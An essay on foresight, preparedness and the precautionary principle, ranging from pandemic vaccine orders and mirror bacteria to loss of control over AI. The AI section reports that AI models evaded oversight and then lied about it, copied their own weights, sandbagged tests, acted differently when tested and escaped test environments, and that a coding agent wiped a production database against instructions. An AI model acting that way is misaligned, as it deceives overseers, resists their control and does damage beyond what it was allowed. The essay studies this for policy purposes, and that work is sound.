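# Foresight and preparedness in governing technologies that could cause harm

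## What foresight and preparedness mean

Foresight and preparedness are ways of dealing with harm that a technology could cause but has not yet caused. Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures to make better choices now. Preparedness means having the plans, people, powers and equipment to limit harm if it comes. Governments have needed both for nuclear power, genetic engineering and pandemics, and they now need them for artificial intelligence (AI).

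The situation is much the same each time. Scientists, engineers or officials can describe a credible way in which a technology could do serious damage, but the damage has not happened and nobody can prove that it will. A minister, a regulator or a company board must still decide what to do, and doing nothing is also a decision. Acting early may mean paying for protection against a danger that never arrives, or losing the benefits of a useful invention, but people may be hurt if decision-makers wait for proof.

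### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast states how likely a particular event is, or when it will happen. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff, in *A Dearth of Numbers* (2013), describes one from the 1840s. William Farr of the British General Register Office combined census figures with parish death registers to follow a group of infants, on paper, through their whole lives. Farr had "little doubt" that about 9,000 of them would be alive at the census of 1921, a number that could be checked once that census was taken.

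The results of foresight are harder to check. In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, the geographer Ben Anderson (2010) gives the example of a study of infrastructure and climate change by the British government's Foresight directorate. The directorate produced four scenarios, each with an invented history from 2005 to 2055, an artist's impression and short stories about people living in that world. One of them, "tribal trading", begins after a series of extreme climatic events and ends in empty cities and clustered rural communities. The directorate warned readers against using any one scenario as a prediction. It wanted people to compare how today's decisions would fare in all four. It spent a year discussing the scenarios with businesses, including retail and logistics firms.

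The study's purpose was to improve decisions made decades before 2055, so it will not have failed on its own terms if none of the four worlds has come about by then. That is also a weakness, because scenario writers can be wrong for a whole career without anyone being able to show it, and so don't risk losing credibility as forecasters do when they are repeatedly wrong.

Besides imagining scenarios, Anderson describes calculation and performance as ways of working on an open future. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, uses calculation. It generates about 2,000 possible pandemics that differ in infectiousness, lethality, place of outbreak and countermeasures, then estimates losses across them. In performance, people act out a possible future. On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve former senior US officials played the National Security Council in an exercise called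 Dark Winter, which began with smallpox released in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. At later hearings, members of both houses of Congress heard about the surprise and horror that the lack of preparedness had caused. An exercise like this can reveal a great deal about what would fail if the event happened, but it can't show how likely the event is, although a vivid one may persuade people that it does.

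### Risk and deep uncertainty

How far a forecast can be trusted depends on the evidence for its numbers. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can calculate, usually from a record of how often something has happened before. Car accidents are a risk in this sense. Nobody knows which drivers will crash this year, but, as SSRC's *Catastrophic Risks* explains, the law of large numbers makes the national total predictable, so insurers can use it to set prices.

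Deep uncertainty exists when nobody can supply probabilities that informed people would accept. Those people may also disagree about how the harm would come about, or have failed to imagine some of the outcomes. Anderson distinguishes futures that are uncertain because people have not yet learned enough, where research helps, from indeterminate futures, which no amount of study would settle. The boundary between risk and deep uncertainty is not sharp, because a forecaster can always use judgement to assign a probability to an unprecedented event, even with no run of past cases to test it against.

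The 2009 swine flu pandemic began under deep uncertainty and ended close to ordinary risk. When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico that spring, doctors could count many of the deaths but did not know how many people had caught a mild infection and stayed at home. Epidemiologists call this the problem of the denominator. If fifty people had died, the virus would have killed 5% of those infected if 1,000 people had caught it, but only 0.05% if 100,000 had. Surveys of antibodies in people's blood could show how many had been infected, but they take time, and governments had to order vaccine before the results came in.

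According to Lakoff, the United States spent $1.6 billion on 229 million doses of vaccine. France spent an estimated €500 million on a campaign that immunised a tenth of its population. The virus turned out to be mild, and a bitter argument followed. At a Council of Europe hearing, the German epidemiologist Ulrich Keil pointed out that about 359,000 Germans had died of cardiovascular disease in 2007, and none of SARS or avian flu. Reporters at the *British Medical Journal* found that vaccine manufacturers had paid some of the leading influenza experts as consultants. A World Health Organization review committee answered in 2011 that the pandemic's severity had remained very uncertain until well after countries had to place their orders.

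Lakoff interprets the dispute as a clash between two kinds of reasoning. Keil reasoned like an actuary, using past deaths to work out the best use of money, while the officials were watching for an event with no past record. Both had a point, but a health minister in June 2009 could not have learned from Keil's figures how dangerous the new virus was. The committee's answer is a better defence of the decision to order vaccine than of the contracts that France, Germany and Britain were trying to renegotiate by the winter.

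### Preparedness and its neighbours

Ordering vaccine against a virus that is already spreading is an act of preparedness. Preparedness is easy to confuse with several other ways of acting on a future harm, which Anderson distinguishes mainly by when each one intervenes.

Precaution means restricting an activity before its harm has been proved. It starts once somebody has identified a definite threat and aims to halt the process before the damage becomes irreversible. A moratorium on a new technology is a typical measure, and the precautionary principle in environmental law is the best-known formal statement of the idea. Much of the argument over precaution is about whether the restriction is proportionate to the threat.

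Pre-emption starts even earlier, before any definite threat has formed, by changing the conditions from which one might grow. Anderson's main example is the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Another is the deliberate creation of new viruses as part of work on controlling infectious disease. Both examples show the danger that the intervention itself can create new threats.

Preparedness concerns what happens after the event has begun. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, British authorities planned rest centres and emergency medical centres for people caught up in a disaster, and businesses kept back-up communication systems in anonymous industrial units. These measures do not make a flood or a bomb less likely, whereas prevention removes or weakens a cause that people already understand, as vaccination against measles does. Insurance spreads the cost afterwards without changing the event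 or its immediate effects, and it works only when insurers can estimate how often they will have to pay. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that preparedness becomes prominent for events whose probability nobody can calculate and whose consequences could be catastrophic.

A government can use several of these approaches on the same danger, and its choice affects who bears the burden. A moratorium burdens the people who would have sold or used the technology, while a stockpile lets the technology go ahead at taxpayers' expense.

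In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Lakoff lists the usual techniques of preparedness: early warning systems, simulation exercises, coordinated response plans and measures of readiness. Many of them come from Cold War planning for nuclear attack. *Preparedness Indicators* (Lakoff, 2022) describes Mobilization Plan D-Minus, a classified American plan of 1957 that set out where the bombs were imagined to fall and then, in dozens of pages of tables, which agency would do what. The Agriculture Department, for instance, was to develop food rationing. Planners later applied the method to other emergencies. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, founded in the late 1970s, adopted "all-hazards planning", reasoning that earthquakes, industrial accidents and enemy attacks all call for warning, coordination and recovery, so one set of capabilities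 can serve for many disasters.

Nobody can fully test preparedness until the event arrives. The US Department of Homeland Security had included a major hurricane among the fifteen disasters it chose to plan for, yet the response to Katrina failed badly. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ranked 195 countries by their readiness for an epidemic, placing the United States first, South Korea ninth and Vietnam fiftieth. In the first year of Covid-19 the United States had one of the highest death tolls among the advanced industrial countries, while South Korea and Vietnam did far better in the early stages. Lakoff points out that such an index assesses a country's capacity to respond to something that has not happened, rather than the present health of its population.

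Some causes of failure also lie outside the scope of preparedness plans. In *Succeeding through Failure*, Lakoff told the anthropologist Joanne Nucho that these include social inequality, political polarisation and distrust of experts. When a response goes wrong, officials tend to conclude that they need more exercises and better warning systems, and seldom ask whether preparedness was the right approach. This criticism is fair, though it is a stronger argument against relying on preparedness alone than against preparing at all.

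### Collingridge's dilemma

Restricting a technology and preparing for its effects both depend on timing. The best-known account of why the timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested, consumers have adjusted their lives, and other systems have grown up around the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

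His illustration was the British Royal Commission on motor cars, which sat in the first decade of the twentieth century and worried most about road dust. Dust was the chief cause of public feeling against the car, according to a list of headings that an officer of the motorists' associations drew up, published in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905). The commissioners, under Lord Selby, concluded that a well-built road of hard stone would produce far less of it. In July 1908, the MP Harold Cox complained of dust and damaged roads and asked the responsible minister to consider banning from the public highway any vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground (Hansard, 1908).

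Against that, ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), an Australian academies' study, lists several consequences: congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and the land that roads and parking take up. The commissioners evidently had collisions in mind, since they recommended a limit of twelve miles an hour in towns and villages and at dangerous corners, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*. Congestion and the reshaping of towns were harder to foresee. They appear only when a large part of the population drives, so no test of a car in 1905 would have revealed them.

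Collingridge proposed that people favour decisions they can correct, rather than try harder to predict. As Genus and Stirling describe his approach, a decision is better when people can discover a mistake quickly, when the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and when the remedy is cheap. He called the expense of the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody can know this cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also advised keeping several technical options open and continuing to monitor a technology after it is established.

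For Collingridge, the signs that a technology would be hard to correct were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. An energy supply made up of many small generators is easier to redirect than one that depends on a few very large ones. It may also cost more to run, since it gives up economies of scale, and Collingridge accepted the extra cost. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would gain influence over powerful firms and ministries.

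Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often milder than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that a new technology frequently does harm through channels regulators already understand, such as smoke, waste or energy use. Control lags and then catches up, as it did with car exhaust. Civil aviation has become very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations run the system. The article finds risks harder to manage when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the outcome depends heavily on how people and politics respond, or when the technology consists of broad and weakly defined capabilities, all of which describes general-purpose AI rather well.

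According to the article, letting control lag behind a technology is tolerable only if the damage builds up gradually and people can still reverse it. Collingridge's remedy depends on the same condition, because it assumes that somebody will be able to correct the mistake. An engineered organism that reproduces in the wild could make correction impossible, and so could a weapon that kills very large numbers of people in a few weeks. Any protection a society has against such harms will mostly be what it put in place beforehand.

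A society that has noticed a technology's potential for harm then faces three questions. Is that potential reason enough to prepare, even if nobody expects to lose control of the technology? How can governments and companies govern a technology in advance, when they know so little about it? And what staff, knowledge, money and legal powers do public institutions need to do this well?

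## Potential for harm and loss of control

A technology has potential for harm if there is a credible way it could cause serious damage, regardless of who or what brings the damage about. Loss of control means that a technology operates or spreads without anyone being able to direct or stop it. Either can occur without the other, though people often discuss them as one danger. A missile crew that aims at a hospital and hits it does great harm while remaining in control of the missile. A dead satellite is out of control because nobody can steer it, but it will usually burn up in the atmosphere without hurting anyone.

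Safety regulators use "loss of control" in many ways, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in a survey for Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. American road-safety officials apply the phrase to a car that veers off its driver's intended path. Nuclear regulators apply it to a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl, and also to a radioactive source that has gone missing. In US defence documents it can describe an enemy seizing a weapon, even though the enemy may then have full control of it.

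People preparing for loss of control need to distinguish two kinds of event. In the first, something spreads and nobody can recall it, as happened after settlers released rabbits in Australia. It needs no purpose, only the ability to multiply faster than people can remove it. In the second, an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by taking its own actions, acts against the wishes of those in charge of it. Inspection may be less reliable in the second case, because an artificial agent might behave better when an inspector is watching.

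### Harm with people in control

Nerve agents such as sarin kill by blocking an enzyme that muscles need to relax. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped nerve agents and mustard gas on the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. In 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen. Attackers can't fully control a cloud of gas because it can drift with the wind, but the chemical doesn't reproduce and it breaks down in time, so almost all of the danger comes from what its owners want to do with it.

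In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a much worse case of the same kind, which he calls "easy nukes". It starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

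Szilard would have needed other physicists to stop publishing. He could have persuaded few of them without giving a reason, and giving the reason would have spread the secret. Even if he and Albert Einstein had convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, physicists shut out of their field would have speculated about the reason for the ban, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Confiscating glass would have missed the fragments scattered across the landscape. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to "see what would happen" would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

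The failure in this story is the state's inability to control people. Nobody loses control of a bomb, since each one goes off where and when somebody wants it to. The recipe has spread beyond recall, and Bostrom remarks that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent". But if that counted as loss of control, so would publishing a method of picking locks, and the term would cover a large part of ordinary crime.

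Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a level at which civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless governments gain far greater powers of policing and international coordination. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The thought experiment can't establish that any such invention is possible, but it does show that a catastrophe could happen without an accident or a disobedient machine.

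### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could cause harm through an accidental spill. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, but a laboratory might be able to.

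In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria. Some had hoped to create them one day, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium could escape many immune defences. Experiments have shown that the body struggles to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that set off an immune response. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply in people, animals and plants.

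Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

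The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not trust containment. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical absent from nature, but evolution or human error might undo that safeguard. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a weakened version once it existed. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. A terrorist who released the bacteria would lose control of them almost immediately, so a single event can involve both misuse and loss of control.

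The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms or fund attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some of the chemical ingredients. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, which may have medical uses, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. They expected the ability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away.

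Some specialists think the warning went too far. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the chemist David Perrin thought the article exaggerated the danger, though he found the accompanying technical report more reasoned. Perrin wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, the many traits that make a microbe virulent, and the drugs already available. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a co-host of a September 2026 conference on mirror life in Singapore concedes that many of the risks are extrapolations that nobody could confirm without making the organism. This is an extreme form of the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may be needless but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The scientists' case is easier to accept because chemists can make the useful molecules by other means, so little would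 be lost under a ban.

Official bodies have responded mostly with advice. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while the British research funder UKRI only added mirror life to its guidance on research that could be misused. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board advised in *Mirror Life* that international guardrails be set well before mirror life becomes possible.

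The firmest measure so far is *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and the prohibition covers the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not bind private companies spending their own money. The research-training provider CITI Program notes that stopping all such work would require further legislation. There is also no binding global ban on this research.

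The remaining disagreement is about where regulators should draw the line. An expert roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life*, wanted them to separate single mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself. This does not settle how to treat the steps in between. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling, from non-living chemicals, a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and not alive in the usual sense, but the same skills would help someone trying to make a mirror cell. A Straits Times contributor suggests increasing scrutiny as research begins to combine these abilities, and warns that the time available may be shorter than it seemed in 2024.

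### Loss of control over AI

People can use AI to cause harm even when it does what they tell it to. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take back the copies. An AI agent might also act against its operators' wishes and, if it could copy itself, spread to other computers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a panel of experts wrote for governments, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, the systems undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer govern the result.

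The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly than the Safety Report does, covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real incident in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The incident arguably meets the European definition but not the Safety Report's, because people easily regained control.

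In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues propose three degrees in place of one definition:

| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe harm, such as human extinction | No |

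The $1.4 billion threshold is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of which events matter nationally. To build the scale, the researchers reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 detailed enough to estimate economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The least damaging would cost about $30 billion, so none of them is a deviation. That lowest degree describes the kind of failure that already happens.

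The scale has two weaknesses. It is meant to combine the severity of a harm with its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt, but the researchers used the same dollar figure for both, so the graph contains only one measurement. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, and the scale has no obvious place for a future in which people live comfortably but can never again overrule the machines. The three degrees are still useful to a minister, who can ask whether a warning is about a wiped database, a damaged power grid or the end of humanity.

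### What each danger requires one to believe

Serious misuse can happen only if a technology lets people do great damage, someone wants to do that damage, and that person can get access to the technology and avoid being stopped. History shows that some people want to do such damage. The debate about AI is mostly over how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, which is why some forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of AI-aided epidemics.

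Active loss of control has no comparable history. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Such systems would need abilities that include hiding their behaviour, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to regain control. Some experts think AI will never have these abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible.

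AI models have shown some of the feared behaviour in laboratory experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. One model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Others scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The report concluded in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control, but the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

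Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the experimental evidence in 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of them separately scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Uuk and two of the five co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, so the verdict is more cautious than the institute's position might suggest.

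Their reservations about particular experiments are convincing. In one study of 16 models, a model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful, so the result may show problem-solving rather than a wish to survive. The scores also depend on who assigns them, since a stricter reader would call most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one could call strategic deception highly plausible.

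The assessment covers models only up to mid-2025 and is partly out of date. Uuk and colleagues leaned against the idea that models are aware of their situation, partly because a model may recognise a test from its training data. A few months before their paper appeared, the Safety Report found that newer models regularly identify tests as tests. This matters even if the cause is memorisation, because a test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model behaves differently when tested.

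Passive loss of control requires fewer assumptions. It could happen without any system having hostile goals, if firms and governments under pressure from competitors kept delegating decisions until nobody could follow what the systems were doing. The process would be slow, and it would be hard to produce in a laboratory. Uuk and colleagues left it out of their assessment.

### Which danger should motivate preparation

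Some people argue that ordinary harm and misuse already justify preparing for AI, and that talk of loss of control distracts from them. One of this argument's strengths is that it avoids the most disputed premises, so a government can act on it without settling what goals future AI systems will have. It also suits agencies with limited staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate. Uuk and colleagues accept that overestimating the danger could divert regulators from "more immediate and measurable harms". Stix and colleagues, who take loss of control very seriously, worry that using the phrase for minor failures will raise false alarms and make everyone else more sceptical.

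The opposing view is that loss of control needs its own work, started early, because measures against misuse don't cover it. An AI company deals with misuse by refusing dangerous requests, checking who its customers are and closing accounts. These measures are meant to stop harm by users, and they do little about a model that pursues a goal of its own while carrying out an innocent request. Finding such a model requires testing for deception, and the model may behave well during the test.

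Stix and colleagues also see reason for haste, because they expect commercial and strategic pressure to put AI into power grids, armed forces and AI research itself, with ever wider permissions, until a single malfunction could cause a disaster. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and want governments to have testing, monitoring and emergency plans ready before society reaches it. They think society would then very likely face a threat of loss of control at some point, since no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults. That is probably right given unlimited time, but it gives a government little idea whether to expect the threat in three years or thirty.

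Uuk and colleagues also argue that regulators should not demand the same strength of evidence for every risk. A responsible laboratory won't release a dangerous model to find out whether it can survive in the world, just as nobody can safely test a mirror bacterium in a forest, so the best evidence may never exist. Anyone with an untestable fear could use this argument, but Uuk and colleagues limit that problem by drawing modest conclusions from it. They ask for continued monitoring and better tests, and reject both dismissal and "short-term alarm".

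The risk of misuse is reason enough for a government to begin preparing for AI, whatever its view on loss of control. But preparing for misuse will not necessarily address loss of control. Whether work on loss of control is a distraction depends on how much it competes with work on misuse for the same people and money, and a fair amount of the work serves both purposes.

Some safeguards can reduce both deliberate misuse and unintended harm. Giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, for example, limits the damage if the system goes wrong or a hacker takes it over. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of how well models persuade people, or copy themselves to other machines, are relevant to fraudsters and malware as well as to disobedient agents. Strong security around a model's weights would hinder both a thief and a model trying to send out a copy of itself. In biology,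 screening orders for synthetic DNA hinders both terrorists and reckless laboratories.

Research on why models develop unintended goals, and on how to detect those goals, mainly addresses loss of control, so it is the work most likely to go unfunded if preventing misuse is the only motive. Emergency plans address both risks, because when an AI system starts attacking other computers, the officials who must cut it off may not know for hours whether a person is directing it.

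## Is potential harm a good enough reason to prepare?

A government can have good reason to prepare for a technology's dangers even if nobody expects to lose control of the technology. The argument has three premises:

1. There is a credible way in which the technology could cause serious harm.
2. Some preparations cost little beside the loss they would reduce.
3. Waiting for proof may leave too little time to prepare.

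If these premises are true, some preparation makes sense now. They don't depend on who or what would cause the harm, so they apply both to a nerve agent that somebody might release on purpose and to a bacterium that might escape from a laboratory. People reason similarly when they buy a smoke alarm. They have no evidence that their house will catch fire, but they know how fires start, the alarm is cheap, and buying one after a fire starts would be too late.

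The conclusion leaves open how much a government should spend, which dangers it should deal with first, and whether it should restrict the technology at all. Someone could accept it and still oppose every proposed ban on AI. But a minister who accepts the premises can't justify doing nothing on the grounds alone that nobody has been hurt yet.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning mainly through the precautionary principle, which has many versions. In 2002 Neil Manson argued that they all share a three-part structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) summarise in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition describes the harm that an activity might do. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what people should do when both conditions are met,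 which can range from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the term "harm condition" instead of "damage condition" and treats all three parts of the principle as adjustable. He defines a version of the principle as a statement that meeting a particular harm condition and a particular knowledge condition is enough to justify a particular remedy. One version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of such harm before replacing the activity with a feasible alternative, if one existed.

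Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is the best-known example of the precautionary principle. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Its standard of evidence is lenient, because governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

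Turner and Hartzell note that someone could comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as they never gave scientific uncertainty as their reason. Steel thinks such a principle is still useful because it rules out any way of making decisions that stalls when the science is uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this would rule out cost-benefit analysis in some cases, since analysts need numerical probabilities before they can begin. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such weak versions a truism, but he also cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

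The argument for preparing has the same three parts as other precautionary arguments: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The possible harm must be serious, there must be a credible account of how it could happen, and the remedy is cheap preparation. Critics have attacked precautionary reasoning on all three points.

### Almost anything could cause harm

People can imagine a disaster resulting from any invention. Manson considered a version of the precautionary principle in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, and compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief because unbelievers might face eternal punishment. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe only out of prudence. The same reply works against precautions justified only by a possible catastrophe. A ban on genetically modified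 crops might prevent an ecological disaster, but it might also cause a famine.

Demanding more evidence creates the opposite difficulty, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If a threat counts only once scientists have good evidence of how likely and how bad it is, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

Asking for a credible explanation of the harm, rather than an estimate of its probability, avoids both difficulties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethicist David Resnik holds that a threat is plausible when there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with a known case or a good fit with established knowledge. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still very unlikely. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could explain each step of the harm they feared, and experiments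 supported part of their explanation. This standard excludes a claim that a new kind of kettle could end civilisation, because nobody can give a credible explanation of how it would.

This test rules out fanciful fears but leaves many real ones, and no government has the staff to treat them all equally. People are also poor at choosing among them. Sunstein observes that the public worries a lot about air travel and very little about heat waves, because plane crashes come to mind more easily. The argument gives officials a reason to do something about each credible danger, but they still have to compare dangers to decide how much to do.

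### Precautions carry risks of their own

Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. A regulator who followed it strictly would have to reject every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves other patients untreated. Closing nuclear power stations removes the risk of a meltdown but may lead people to burn more coal.

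Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the effects. They feel losses more keenly than equivalent gains, assume nature is benign, and forget that regulation has side effects elsewhere. Someone who considers only the risks of a new crop will find the precautionary answer obvious until they also think about malnutrition.

Some defenders of the principle reply that it should apply only above a minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this does not help when the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also reaches that level. Steel therefore requires precautions to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, people should prefer the cheaper ones. In Steel's example of pre-emptive war, if every version that recommends the 2003 invasion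 of Iraq would also recommend against it because of the harm the war might do, the principle can't justify the invasion.

Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle does little to weaken the case for cheap preparation. He accepts weak versions of the principle, and says that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected toll is one death.

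Preparations that seem inexpensive may have other drawbacks. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine might leak it. A detailed public account of how an attack would work could help an attacker. Checking how people use AI systems takes away some of their privacy. An agency set up to watch for a danger has an incentive to keep finding it, and officials who have a plan may feel safer than they are and allow more risk. Even with such drawbacks counted, a tabletop exercise or a register of emergency equipment is clearly worthwhile, but making a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it may not be.

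### Later decisions rest on better evidence

A government that waits may learn that the danger is smaller than it seemed, or different, and can then choose a better measure. Governments that ordered large quantities of swine flu vaccine in 2009 were trying to renegotiate their contracts by the winter. A poor early measure can also stay in place after it stops being useful, because officials and companies have organised their work around it.

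For example, some proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That made sense when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. More recently, they have also made large gains by letting models use more computing power while answering. A rule based only on training misses part of this progress, and a legislature that had waited might have written a better one.

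There are two good reasons to prepare before the evidence of harm is conclusive. First, gathering evidence is part of preparing, because somebody has to run the tests, record the accidents and get access to the technology. Second, some harms cannot be shown conclusively until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Protective measures may also take years to put in place, so even a clear warning can come too late.

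Waiting can also have effects that are hard to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when decision-makers are uncertain, expect to learn more, and face an irreversible option, they should attach extra value to the reversible ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest, which people can leave standing this year and still fell next year, but can hardly restore once they have felled it. Here the argument favours delaying the felling. With greenhouse gases it favours early action, because the gases remain in the atmosphere for a century or more.

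The objection is therefore strong against early measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a large factory or a permanent ban, but weak against a monitoring programme that a government can close after two years.

### The cost-loss rule

Under a simple rule from weather forecasting, protection that would prevent the whole loss is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should use whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

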